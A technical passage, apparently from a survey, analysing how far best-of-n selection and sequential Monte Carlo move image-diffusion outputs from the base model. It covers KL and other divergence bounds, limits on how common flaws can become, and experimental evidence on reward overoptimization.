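where $\delta$ is the largest probability of any outcome. The sum is the probability that two independent draws coincide. If $n^2\delta$ is far below 1, repeats are rare and the formula is nearly exact. In the other direction, if the top-scoring outcome has base probability $\varepsilon$, the gap for large $n$ is at least about $\log(n\varepsilon)$. The true divergence levels off at $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, because by then best-of-n almost always returns that outcome.

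The divergence can also level off and then rise again. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, the best of five outcomes has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. The divergence settles early, near $\log 4$, because the second-best outcome wins almost every time. It climbs again at around 10,000 draws, when batches start to include the best outcome. Something similar could happen with an image reward that gives a rare flaw a high score. A search over a few hundred images might never find the flaw, while a much larger one would return it regularly.

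How much the correction matters for text depends on the prompt. Gui and colleagues argue that the formula is almost exact in practice, since a language model has a huge number of possible responses and each is improbable. This is reasonable for long answers, but when Beirami and colleagues gave Gemma 9B the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula already overestimated the KL divergence at about 20 draws. Studies that plot results against the formula therefore sometimes make best-of-n look less efficient per nat than it is.

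### Continuous scores and tied scores

It matters whether different images receive the same score. Repeated outputs are not a concern, because two seeds practically never give an image generator the same latent.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs. The proof relies on the data processing inequality, which guarantees that the KL divergence between two distributions does not increase when both go through the same processing step, deterministic or random.

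Mroueh starts with $n$ independent exponential random variables. The largest of them has a KL divergence of exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from a single one. An increasing function turns an exponential variable into a reward with the same distribution as the base model's rewards. Because the function preserves order, it turns the largest variable into the largest reward. A random step then picks one of the base model's images with that reward. Neither step can raise the divergence, so $\log n - (n-1)/n$ is an upper bound for the images. The proof requires the same random step to work for base images and selected ones, which it does if best-of-n breaks ties at random, since selection then depends only on the reward.

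Mroueh proves equality when there are infinitely many outputs, $F$ is continuous and strictly increasing, and every output has its own score. An image reward cannot meet the last condition because it reduces thousands of numbers to one, so many different images must share a score. But the formula is still exact for images if $F$ is continuous, because the chance of drawing two images with the same score is then zero. The density ratio depends only on an image's score, so averaging the log of the ratio over images gives the same result as averaging it over scores.

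Preference rewards rarely give two images the same score. HPS, for example, never tied on Hong and colleagues' 202 image pairs, whereas the object detector Grounding DINO tied on most of them. Rounding matters little unless it is very coarse. If a score had only 100 levels, all equally common, the divergence at $n = 16$ would be about 0.001 nats below the formula. At $n = 1{,}000$, though, best-of-n would almost always return an image from the top level, so the divergence would be 4.60 nats, against 5.91 from the formula. The upper bound on this gap is very loose. For 100 levels at $n = 16$, it is 4.8 nats, more than the entire divergence the formula gives.

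A pass/fail reward is the extreme case. Suppose a text-recognition check passes 25% of the base model's images for some prompt, and the sampler draws 16. All 16 fail with probability $0.75^{16} \approx 0.010$, so the selected image passes about 99% of the time. The divergence is

$$0.990\,\log\frac{0.990}{0.25} + 0.010\,\log\frac{0.010}{0.75} \approx 1.32 \text{ nats},$$

compared with 1.84 from the formula. It can never exceed $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, however many images the sampler draws. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table, where the column for a 50% pass rate is the fair coin again:

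| n | Continuous score | 50% pass | 25% pass | 1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 4.60 |

The formula can give too high a value for two reasons. When passes are common, a few draws are enough to find one, and the rest make no difference. When passes are rare, most batches contain only failures, and picking among them at random is the same as drawing from the base model.

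The limit of $\log 4$ is the divergence that results from keeping only the images that pass. Beirami and colleagues analyse a sampler that does this by redrawing until an image passes. With a pass rate of $w$, it needs $1/w$ draws on average and its divergence is $\log(1/w)$. They also show how to estimate that divergence without knowing $w$. If the first pass comes on draw $M$, the estimate is $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{M-1}$, or zero if $M = 1$. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many runs converges to the true value. The method is convenient for image generators because it doesn't require the probability of any image.

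This reduction in divergence disappears if a second score breaks the ties. Suppose the sampler ranks passing images above failing ones, then ranks the images within each group by aesthetic score. The combined ranking has essentially no ties, so the KL divergence for best-of-16 is again 1.84 nats. The extra divergence comes from selecting on the aesthetic score, so any flaws in that score also affect which images are chosen.

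### From latents to pixels

One can measure the KL divergence on the latents or on the decoded pixels. Decoding cannot raise it, by the data processing inequality, but can lower it. Suppose two latents are equally likely under the base model and decode to the same image, and selection makes one three times as likely while leaving the other's probability unchanged. The image becomes twice as likely. Per unit of the image's base probability, the two latents together contribute $\frac12(3\log 3 + 1\log 1) \approx 1.65$ to the divergence, while the image contributes only $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$.

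In best-of-n, decoding latents to pixels usually doesn't change the KL divergence from the base model. The reward scores the decoded image, so two latents that decode to the same pixels get the same score and the same density ratio. Decoding can lower the divergence if the reward scores latents directly, and compressing the image after selection can also lower it.

Best-of-n keeps or discards a whole denoising trajectory according to the score of its final image, so the trajectory's density changes by the same factor as the image's. The path KL of best-of-n therefore equals its output KL, whereas the path KL of other methods can be far larger. In a flow model that adds no noise during sampling, the divergence of best-of-n comes entirely from the starting noise. Best-of-n selects only noise arrays that the base model could have drawn, but it overrepresents those that lead to high scores.

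### Other divergences and the limit of n

KL divergence averages a function of the density ratio $w = p_n/p_{\text{base}}$ over the base model's images. Mroueh's argument also works for many divergences that average other functions of $w$, because the data processing inequality holds for them. Each row of the next table uses a different function. The bounds are exact when the score is continuous.

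| Divergence | Function averaged | Bound for best-of-n | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $w\log w$ | $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$ | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.62 |
| Total variation | $\frac12\lvert w-1\rvert$ | $n^{-1/(n-1)} - n^{-n/(n-1)}$ | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Hellinger | $(1-\sqrt{w})^2$ | $\frac{2(1-\sqrt{n})^2}{n+1}$ | 0.40 | 1.06 | 1.60 |
| Chi-squared | $(w-1)^2$ | $\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$ | 1.29 | 7.26 | 49.3 |
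| KL with the distributions swapped | $-\log w$ | $n - 1 - \log n$ | 1.61 | 12.2 | 94.4 |

Total variation is the easiest to interpret because it is the largest change in the probability of any property of the images. At $n = 16$, it is 78 percentage points. The share of images scoring in the base model's top 17% changes by this much, rising from 17% to 95%.

The swapped KL divergence grows almost in proportion to $n$ because it gives more weight to images that selection nearly eliminates. Best-of-16 makes low-scoring images extremely rare, but this has little effect on the ordinary KL divergence, which averages over the images that remain. Selection can therefore nearly eliminate a style that is common for a prompt but scores low, while the ordinary KL divergence stays modest.

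The density ratio is never greater than $n$. A selected image is always one of the $n$ draws, so if it has some property, at least one draw had it, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times the base rate. This argument doesn't use $F$, so it holds even with tied scores, a flawed reward or a person making the choice. Best-of-n can therefore make an artifact at most $n$ times as common as it is under the base model.

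A small KL divergence alone gives no such guarantee, because it is an average and can stay small even when a rare output becomes far more common. Suppose a base model produces a certain distortion in four of every ten billion images, and an optimized generator produces it in one of every ten. If nothing else has changed, the divergence is about 1.84 nats, the same as for best-of-16, but the distortion is about 250 million times as common. Best-of-16 could have made it at most 16 times as common, or fewer than seven images in a billion.

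Mroueh's bound on the Rényi divergence connects the two measures. This is a family of divergences with a parameter $a$ (usually written $\alpha$, which here is the temperature), and larger values of $a$ give more weight to large density ratios. For best-of-n the bound is

$$D_a \le \frac{1}{a-1}\log\frac{n^a}{a(n-1)+1}.$$

As $a$ approaches 1, this expression becomes the KL formula. As $a$ grows without limit, it approaches $\log n$, the log of the largest possible density ratio. For $n = 16$, its value rises from 1.84 to 2.77 nats between these limits. The gap is less than one nat for every $n$, so no image under best-of-n has a log density ratio that exceeds the average by as much as one nat. Another method may have the same KL divergence but a far larger maximum log ratio.

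### One prompt at a time

All these bounds hold for each prompt separately, so they also hold for an average over prompts. Gui and colleagues point out that with a continuous score, the divergence is the same for every prompt. At $n = 16$ it is 1.84 nats, whether selection raises a prompt's average score a lot or hardly at all.

With a pass/fail reward, the divergence varies with the prompt's pass rate, and averaging the pass rates before calculating it gives the wrong answer. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 25% and the other half have 1%. At $n = 16$, the divergences are 1.32 and 0.27 nats, which average 0.80. Calculating the divergence from the overall pass rate of 13% would give 1.49 nats.

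The bounds also assume a single choice among finished images. Beirami and colleagues consider a version that chooses repeatedly during generation, and note that its stages could be the denoising steps of a diffusion model. The sampler produces $n$ short continuations, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. Each choice adds at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats to the KL divergence. With 50 denoising steps and a choice among four continuations every ten steps, the limit is about 3.2 nats, and a trajectory can become up to $4^5 = 1{,}024$ times as likely as under the base model. This takes 200 denoising steps, as many as ordinary best-of-4, which has a limit of 0.64 nats.

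## What happens to reward and image quality as more samples are searched?

Drawing more images raises the best score found, but each doubling of the number of images adds less than the one before. In experiments with about 100 images per prompt, automatic judges usually rate the selected images higher overall, but scores on metrics that conflict with the reward fall slightly.

### The reward that n images buy

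Suppose a prompt's scores follow a Gaussian distribution, and let $z$ be an image's score in standard deviations above the mean. The best of n images has an average $z$ of

$$\delta_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\varphi(z)\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of a standard Gaussian and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$. This comes to 1.77 for 16 images, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

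To judge whether best-of-n spends its KL divergence well, we can compare it with the reward-tilted distribution, which reaches any given average reward with the least divergence. For a gain of $\delta$ standard deviations it is

$$p^*(x) = p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\delta z(x) - \tfrac{\delta^2}{2}\right),$$

whose scores are again Gaussian, with the same spread and a mean higher by $\delta$. Its temperature is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\delta$. Its divergence is

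$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}\!\left[\delta z(x) - \tfrac{\delta^2}{2}\right] = \delta^2 - \tfrac{\delta^2}{2} = \tfrac{\delta^2}{2},$$

so a gain of $\delta$ costs any method at least $\delta^2/2$ nats.

| Images drawn, n | Average gain (standard deviations) | Least KL for that gain (nats) | KL of best-of-n (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
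| 16 | 1.77 | 1.56 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.14 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.25 | 5.91 |
| 2 million | 5.00 | 12.5 | 13.5 |

Best-of-16 produces 18% more KL divergence than the minimum needed for the same average score, and best-of-1,000 produces 12% more. Beirami and colleagues cite a later proof that best-of-n's trade-off between score and divergence becomes optimal as n grows. A better method could therefore reduce the divergence very little without lowering the average score, by at most 0.47 nats when matching the gain from searching 100 images.

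In the same model, if the proxy score and the image's real quality are jointly Gaussian with correlation $\rho$, selection raises quality by $\rho\,\delta_n$ of its own standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 0.88 for best-of-16 and 1.62 for best-of-1,000. Quality keeps rising as n grows for any positive correlation. Best-of-n can therefore make images worse only if the correlation is negative or if the relationship changes among the highest scores, for instance because a rare flaw earns a very high score.

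### Scores that selection cannot reach

Best-of-n sampling needs about two million images to raise the reward by 5 standard deviations. At two seconds per image, that would take 46 days for one prompt. Its KL divergence is close to the minimum for that gain, which is only 12.5 nats. Because the minimum is so small, a method that changes the denoising steps or the weights may reach the same gain quite easily.

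In *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, Yeh, Lee and Chen (2024) found that best-of-n with Stable Diffusion 1.4 levelled off at an aesthetic score of around 6.5 after more than 800 images. In another comparison, base images averaged 5.34 with a standard deviation of 0.56, and 18 minutes of best-of-n raised the average to 6.32. Their method, which searches over the noise at every denoising step, reached 7.35 in the same time.

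The Gaussian formula predicts a larger gain than best-of-n achieved. Yeh and colleagues list five seconds per image, so 18 minutes is enough for about 216 images, the best of which should be 2.77 standard deviations above the mean, at 6.9. But the standard deviation of 0.56 probably includes differences between prompts, and best-of-n can only exploit variation within a prompt. A standard deviation measured across prompts therefore overstates how much selection can gain.

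For pass-or-fail rewards, whether selection can match training depends on how often the base model succeeds. Bhatnagar compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained on GenEval with Flow-GRPO, using 398 new prompts. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both passed it. With one image per prompt, the base model was correct on 41.2% of prompts and the trained model on 68.0%. If a correct image was always picked when one existed, the base model needed 7.5 images per prompt to match the trained model.

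The results behind that average differ widely between prompts. On prompts that ask for a position, such as one object left of another, a person looking through eight images from the base model found a correct one only 51.9% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92.4% of the time. On the other prompts, about three base images were enough. The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the base model did not when each had up to 128 tries per prompt. When Bhatnagar gave the base model 1,024 tries at each of these 20, it solved half.

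### How common can a flaw become?

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the base model's images for a prompt have a certain flaw. The chance that at least one of the n draws is flawed gives a slightly stricter limit than n times the base rate:

$$\Pr(\text{selected image is flawed}) \le 1-(1-p)^n.$$

The table gives the highest possible rate in the selected images:

| Flaw rate in base model | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
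|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 56% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The rate of flawed images among those selected reaches the limit if the reward ranks every flawed image above every clean one. If the ranking is unrelated to the flaw, the rate stays at $p$. If every clean image ranks above every flawed one, the rate falls to $p^n$, the chance that all $n$ draws are flawed.

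Most real flaws probably lie well inside these extremes. Suppose a flaw occurs in 1% of images and raises an otherwise Gaussian score by one standard deviation. Numerical integration then gives a flaw rate of about 4% for best-of-16 and 8% for best-of-100, against upper limits of 14.9% and 63%. So a reward can favour a flaw quite strongly while most selected images remain free of it, at least at the values of n people usually use.

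The limit also holds for an average over prompts. Because $1-(1-p)^n$ is concave in $p$, using the average flaw rate in the formula never understates the average limit. Someone could therefore count flaws in a few thousand base images and calculate the worst case for any $n$ before choosing a reward. The calculation requires independent draws, and it is of little use for flaws that are already common.

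### Searching for better noise

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, tested how the choice of reward affects a search over starting noise. They used FLUX.1-dev, with a sampler that is deterministic once the noise is fixed. They call best-of-n "random search".

Ma and colleagues ran their main comparison on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, with a budget of 2,880 network evaluations per prompt. At 30 evaluations per image, this allows 96 images, so the divergence is at most 3.57 nats. They selected images by aesthetic score, CLIPScore, ImageReward, or an ensemble that averages an image's rank under all three. Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated the selected images from 0 to 100 on five qualities, and they averaged the five scores.

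| Selected on | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (base model) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting images by aesthetic score lowered their CLIPScore, and vice versa. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking and suggest that the aesthetic predictor gives higher scores to highly stylized images that stray from the prompt. But both drops were under 3%, and Gemini's rating rose under every reward, so by that measure the search did not overoptimize the reward, though it may have hacked it.

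With the ensemble, Gemini's ratings for originality and emotional resonance rose most as the search grew to 64 rounds. Its rating for visual quality rose only from 93.0 to 93.6, and internal consistency was 97.0 before and after. The internal consistency rating probably best reflects structural faults, so the search seems to have found more interesting pictures but not noticeably sounder ones. The evaluation included no human ratings or artifact counts, so a small change in flaws could easily have gone unnoticed.

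The aesthetic score did less well on T2I-CompBench, a test of compositional accuracy. Selecting images by aesthetic score lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583 and slightly lowered four of the other five measures. Selecting by ImageReward improved all six measures and also beat the ensemble on all six, presumably because the ensemble includes the aesthetic score. Combining rewards in an ensemble reduces the effect of each reward's errors, but it also reduces the influence of the most useful reward.

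Ma and colleagues argue that search avoids the collapse seen in training because it doesn't change the model's weights, so the selected images stay within the distribution the model learned. The limit on flaw rates partly supports this, but best-of-96 could still make a rare flaw up to 96 times as common.

The clearest damage in their experiments was a loss of diversity. They selected images from a smaller model trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, using classifiers that scored how well each image fitted its label. As the search grew, the images became easier to recognize, but past a certain point FID against real photographs got worse. Separate measures of quality and coverage showed that individual images improved while the set covered less of the variety in the photographs. The classifiers score one image at a time, so the search doesn't penalize near-duplicates.

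These results also show that reward rises more and more slowly as selection searches more images. Selecting from 96 images raised the aesthetic score by 0.59, or 2.49 standard deviations if scores are Gaussian within each prompt. Under that assumption, doubling the gain, to an average score of about 7.0, would take nearly two million images per prompt.

### When more images stop helping

The true objective can stop improving long before the sampling budget is used up if the scorer used to pick images is poor. For 75.6% of Bhatnagar's 398 prompts, at least one of 16 base images was correct. PickScore chose a correct image for 46.5% of prompts, CLIPScore for 47.2%, and a vision-language model, asked whether the image showed what the prompt described, for 58.8%. Searching 32 images instead of 16 raised the vision-language model's rate only to 60.3%. The score it gave its chosen images must have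 kept rising on average, so most of the later gain in proxy reward brought no gain in correctness.

The model had been trained on GenEval's own reward, but selecting images with that reward worked no better than selecting them with the vision-language model. On prompts with objects the reward could recognize, it found a correct image for 43.2% of prompts, against 46.0% for the vision-language model.

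Drawing more images can also help little when many of them tie for the top score. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model score images from 1 to 10. Several images shared the top score for over 80% of prompts, and 20 or more shared it for about 30%. They use these scores to prune the pool, then have the model compare the remaining images in pairs.

Flash-BoN uses less compute per candidate by running fewer denoising steps, skipping some layers of the network, and estimating some of its internal values from earlier steps. It completes only the chosen draft at full quality. The best-of-n formula still bounds the divergence from selection, but only relative to what this faster sampler would produce from a random draft. This bound excludes any change caused by the shortcuts.

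Rawal and colleagues also compared rewards by using each one in turn to select images and to evaluate them. Selecting images with a reward raised that reward's own score by 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. The researchers suspect that ImageReward is especially prone to overoptimization, partly because its score rose sharply with even a small pool of images and then stayed flat as the pool grew.

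This evidence is weaker than it looks. ImageReward scores can be zero or negative, so when the starting average is near zero, even a small gain looks large as a percentage. A plateau in the reward being maximized also isn't overoptimization, because the proxy itself has stopped rising. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, selecting on ImageReward improved every other score. General vision-language models may still be safer for choosing images, since Rawal and colleagues found that using them improved every evaluation metric by 6–14%.

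### Local search around a good seed

A sampler can search near an image that already scores well instead of drawing every image independently. The zero-order search in Ma and colleagues' experiments starts from one random noise array, generates images from N nearby arrays, moves to the array whose image scores highest, and repeats. A related method, search over paths, partly denoises several candidates, adds different noise to each, keeps the best, and continues.

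The best-of-n formula does not apply to such searches because later candidates depend on earlier choices. If each move preserves the Gaussian distribution of the starting noise and the search always moves to the better of two neighbours, each round adds at most 0.19 nats of KL divergence, as with repeated choices during denoising. A budget of 96 images allows 48 rounds, so the limit is 9.3 nats, compared with 3.57 for the best of 96 independent draws. The best-of-n limit on flaw rates does not apply either. After 48 choices between two neighbours, a starting array can become up to $2^{48}$ times as likely, so in principle a very rare flaw could appear in almost every image.

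Local search has usually gained less reward than independent sampling. On DrawBench, zero-order search reached an aesthetic score of 6.33 and search over paths 6.31, against 6.38 for independent draws. With ImageReward, the scores were 1.50, 1.49 and 1.58, in the same order. Ma and colleagues suggest that staying near the starting noise reduces verifier hacking, and their ImageNet results show less loss of diversity. But a search that gains less reward would probably cause less of both anyway. They did not compare the searches at matched reward, so their results don't show whether locality itself helps.

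Independent draws also did better when Rawal and colleagues gave every method the same running time. On one benchmark with FLUX.1-dev, best-of-n averaged 0.60 over the time budget, against 0.57 for zero-order search and 0.44 and 0.51 for two searches that prune unfinished images. Those searches spend much of their time scoring intermediate images, and many earlier comparisons didn't count that time. The guided searches also produced candidates that were more alike, and less varied pools tended to give worse final images. This finding doesn't cover variety among the images that users finally receive.

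Other searches use fewer images than best-of-n to reach the same reward. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of denoising paths and uses the scores of finished images to decide which branches to extend. It matched best-of-n on text-to-image tasks with up to five times less compute. Yeh and colleagues' method departs further from ordinary sampling. At each denoising step, it draws several noise arrays, estimates the final reward each would lead to, and blends them into a new array, giving negative weight to those with low estimates. The blend has the right overall size for Gaussian noise but isn't one of the draws, so the method can reach scores that selection among finished images practically never reaches.

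A wider search can do harm if the reward is wrong. Yeh and colleagues searched for images that maximized the aesthetic score. PickScore and HPSv2 rose, but ImageReward fell from an average of about zero to −0.03 and varied more between images. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that images found by search could serve as adversarial examples against the reward model, and suggests using them to train a more robust one.

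In *IMUG-Bench* (2026), the model BAGEL checked its own images and tried again when it found a problem. Its scores peaked after one or two retries, and further retries sometimes lowered them below the score with no retries. With best-of-n, its scores generally kept rising as n increased.

### Softened and early-stopped selection

If very high scores are suspect, one remedy is to avoid always taking the highest. Softened best-of-n draws n images and selects image $i$ with probability

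$$\frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(r_j/\tau)}.$$

A large $\tau$ makes the choice nearly random, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. The rule's KL divergence never exceeds that of best-of-n with the same number of draws. A rule that selects from $n$ independent draws can return an image from a group with total base probability $a$ at most $1-(1-a)^n$ of the time. Best-of-n reaches that limit for the top-scoring group of every size, so no other such rule can concentrate the output more.

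Softening can reduce divergence only slightly at the same reward. In the Gaussian example, best-of-16 uses 1.84 nats, and matching its gain takes at least 1.56. A softened rule would need more than 16 images to come close to that minimum. The main reason to soften is that it may hedge against a single overestimated score. Suppose 15 images have equal scores and a flawed one scores three standard deviations higher. Best-of-n always picks the flawed image. Softened selection picks it 57% of the time with $\tau$ at one standard deviation, and 96% of the time with $\tau$ at half a standard deviation.

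Stopping early is simpler because it only requires drawing fewer images. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a hacking threshold, the strength of optimization beyond which true reward no longer improves, and proposes tuning n or the softness to stay near it. It also proposes randomizing the number of draws to approximate the reward-tilted distribution. Such a threshold doesn't always exist, since true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and then recover. Finding out which applies requires measuring the true objective, which for images usually means paying people to rate them.

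Nobody seems to have published a test of softened best-of-n on an image generator. The nearest evidence comes from a 2026 paper on choosing robot actions, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models*, which softened the choice among 75 candidate actions. Moderate softening raised the rate of safe task completion 8 to 9 points above the unsteered 43.8%, while very soft selection lost most of that gain. No single setting worked best for every type of scoring error, and the paper describes the remedy as modest.

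For language models, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic form of best-of-n and notes earlier findings that combining several reward models reduces hacking without eliminating it. The closest equivalent tested on images is Ma and colleagues' ensemble, which gave the highest Gemini rating on DrawBench. Their search stopped at 96 images, so it is unclear whether the ensemble would still help in a much larger search.

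## How far do particle methods such as sequential Monte Carlo move the outputs?

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) selects among its candidates several times during denoising, so it can move outputs further from the base model than best-of-n does with the same number of images. If four particles follow the base model's own denoising steps and the sampler selects among them five times, the KL divergence from the base model is at most 6.9 nats, compared with at most 1.4 nats for a single selection. Versions that also push the particles along the reward's gradient have no such limit.

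### One run from start to finish

An SMC run starts with $K$ particles, each an independent array of Gaussian noise. At each step, the sampler proposes a slightly less noisy version of every particle. In the simplest form of SMC, the proposal is an ordinary denoising step of the base model.

The sampler then estimates how well each particle will score when it is finished. The network has already predicted the noise in the array, so the sampler can subtract all of it at once to get a rough clean image, $\hat{x}_0(x_t)$. The reward model scores this rough image, which gives an estimated reward $\hat r(x_t) = r(\hat{x}_0(x_t))$. A particle's weight depends on how much its estimate has risen:

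$$w = \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x_{t-1}) - \hat r(x_t)}{\alpha}\right).$$

Next, the sampler resamples by drawing $K$ particles from the current $K$, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. Suppose that at the first selection, where the weights use the whole estimate, four particles have estimated aesthetic scores of 5.2, 5.5, 5.9 and 6.4. At a temperature of 0.5, their shares of the total weight are about 6%, 10%, 23% and 62%. The best particle gets 2.5 copies on average, and the worst has a 79% chance of getting none.

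The copies then drift apart because each receives different noise. A flow model adds no fresh noise, so its copies would stay identical. Oh, Kim and Lee (2026) explain in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* that SMC on a flow model needs a stochastic version of the sampler that matches the original's distribution at each noise level.

Resampling at every step would discard particles over trivial differences in weight. Kim and colleagues resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. If $W_i$ is particle $i$'s share of the total weight, the effective sample size is

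$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} W_i^2}.$$

It equals $K$ when the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. In the example it is about 2.3. When the sampler skips a resampling step, it multiplies each particle's old weight by its next one.

Errors in the early estimates cancel if the particle survives. The product of a particle's weights over the whole run is $\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)$, because each intermediate estimate is added once and subtracted once in the exponent. A particle that gets too much weight early therefore gets correspondingly less later. But if a bad estimate causes the sampler to drop a promising particle, later steps cannot recover it.

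Early estimates are often bad because the rough image approximates the average of all the clean images that could still develop from the noisy array. If the array could become either a red bird or a blue one, the reward model scores a purplish blur. Jain and colleagues tested the one-step prediction on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussian clusters and found it fairly accurate late in sampling but essentially random near the start.

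Even the correct average reward would be the wrong number to use. What matters for the reward-tilted distribution is the soft value,

$$V_t(x_t) = \alpha\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)\,\big|\,x_t\big],$$

where the average is over the ways the base model could finish the image. Suppose one particle is certain to score 6 and another is equally likely to score 5 or 7. At a temperature of 0.5, their soft values are 6 and 6.66. An estimate based on the average reward treats them as equal, so it undervalues particles with uncertain prospects.

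### Temperature as a budget

With enough particles, a run's outputs follow the reward-tilted distribution $p^*$. The log of its density relative to the base model is $r(x)/\alpha - \log Z$, and averaging this over $p^*$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[r]}{\alpha} - \log Z, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}\big[\exp(r/\alpha)\big].$$

The temperature therefore fixes the divergence for a given prompt and reward. Since $\log Z$ is at least the base model's average reward divided by $\alpha$, there is also a simple limit:

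$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}[r]}{\alpha}.$$

At a temperature of 0.5, for example, an average gain of one point means a KL divergence of at most 2 nats. If the scores are Gaussian, the divergence is exactly half this limit.

In practice, the temperature $\alpha$ can be so low that it hardly limits the KL divergence. For their SMC method, DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling), Kim and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01 for the aesthetic score and 0.0001 for PickScore, on a scale where PickScores are well below 1. At those settings, the limit on KL divergence is 100 nats for a gain of one aesthetic point or 0.01 in PickScore. If a prompt's aesthetic scores were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.4, the tilted distribution would average 16 points above the base model. That is unrealistic for a score fitted to ratings from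 1 to 10, and no practical run comes close to it.

Kim and colleagues chose these temperatures by trying several values. They recommend a range in which the push from the reward is between a fifth and five times as strong as classifier guidance, a standard way of steering diffusion models. Used this way, $\alpha$ mostly sets how strong the push is. The divergence also depends on the number of particles and on how the sampler proposes new states.

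The parrot example from the introduction shows how much the outputs depend on the number of particles. The base model makes vivid parrots 10% of the time, and the tilted distribution at a temperature of 0.1 makes them almost every time, at a divergence of 2.30 nats. Suppose a sampler draws $K$ finished images from the base model and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. With four images, it picks a vivid parrot 34% of the time, and the divergence is 0.22 nats. With 16 images, it picks one 81% of the time, and the divergence is 1.42 nats.

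### The budget with few particles

For particles that follow the base model's own steps, a simple counting argument limits the divergence at any temperature. Consider one particular denoising path. Just before the first selection, the $K$ particles are ordinary draws from the base model, so selection makes the path at most $K$ times as likely, as with best-of-n. The survivors continue under the base model, and the next selection again chooses among $K$ candidates, which adds at most another factor of $K$. After $m$ selections,

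$$\frac{p(\text{path})}{p_{\text{base}}(\text{path})} \le K^m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) \le m\log K.$$

The limit on the ratio also holds for finished images, since an image's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that lead to it. Keeping only the highest-scoring particle at the end adds one more selection.

This limit is very loose because it treats every output as if its probability had risen by the largest possible factor. For a single selection among four independent draws, it gives 1.39 nats, while the best-of-n formula gives 0.64. The bound from Beirami and colleagues for blockwise best-of-n, which repeatedly chooses among continuations of one partial image, is also tighter, because each choice adds at most the best-of-n limit. That bound doesn't directly cover SMC, whose candidates usually continue from different partial images, but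 the comparison shows how loose the counting argument is.

| Particles, K | Selections, m | Counting limit for SMC (nats) | Limit for blockwise best-of-K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.93 | 3.18 |
| 16 | 5 | 13.9 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 50 | 69.3 | 31.8 |
| 16 | 50 | 138.6 | 91.8 |

Repeated selection is powerful because the number of complete paths the sampler effectively searches grows exponentially with the number of selections. Beirami and colleagues note that in language models, blockwise selection generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with about a tenth as many candidates.

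The same multiplication applies to flaws. Suppose a distortion occurs in one of every 10,000 base images. Best-of-4 can raise its rate to at most 0.04%. Selecting among four particles five times could raise it to about 10%, but only if the estimated reward favours the distortion at every selection. Early estimates are too blurred to show most small structural faults, so this worst case is more plausible for properties that are visible early, such as colour and layout.

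A run with many selections can also stay far below its limit. If the estimated rewards differ by much less than $\alpha$, the weights are nearly equal and selection changes little. If the sampler selects on random errors in the early estimates, it adds to the path KL by changing which paths survive, but it may not change the final images or add to the output KL.

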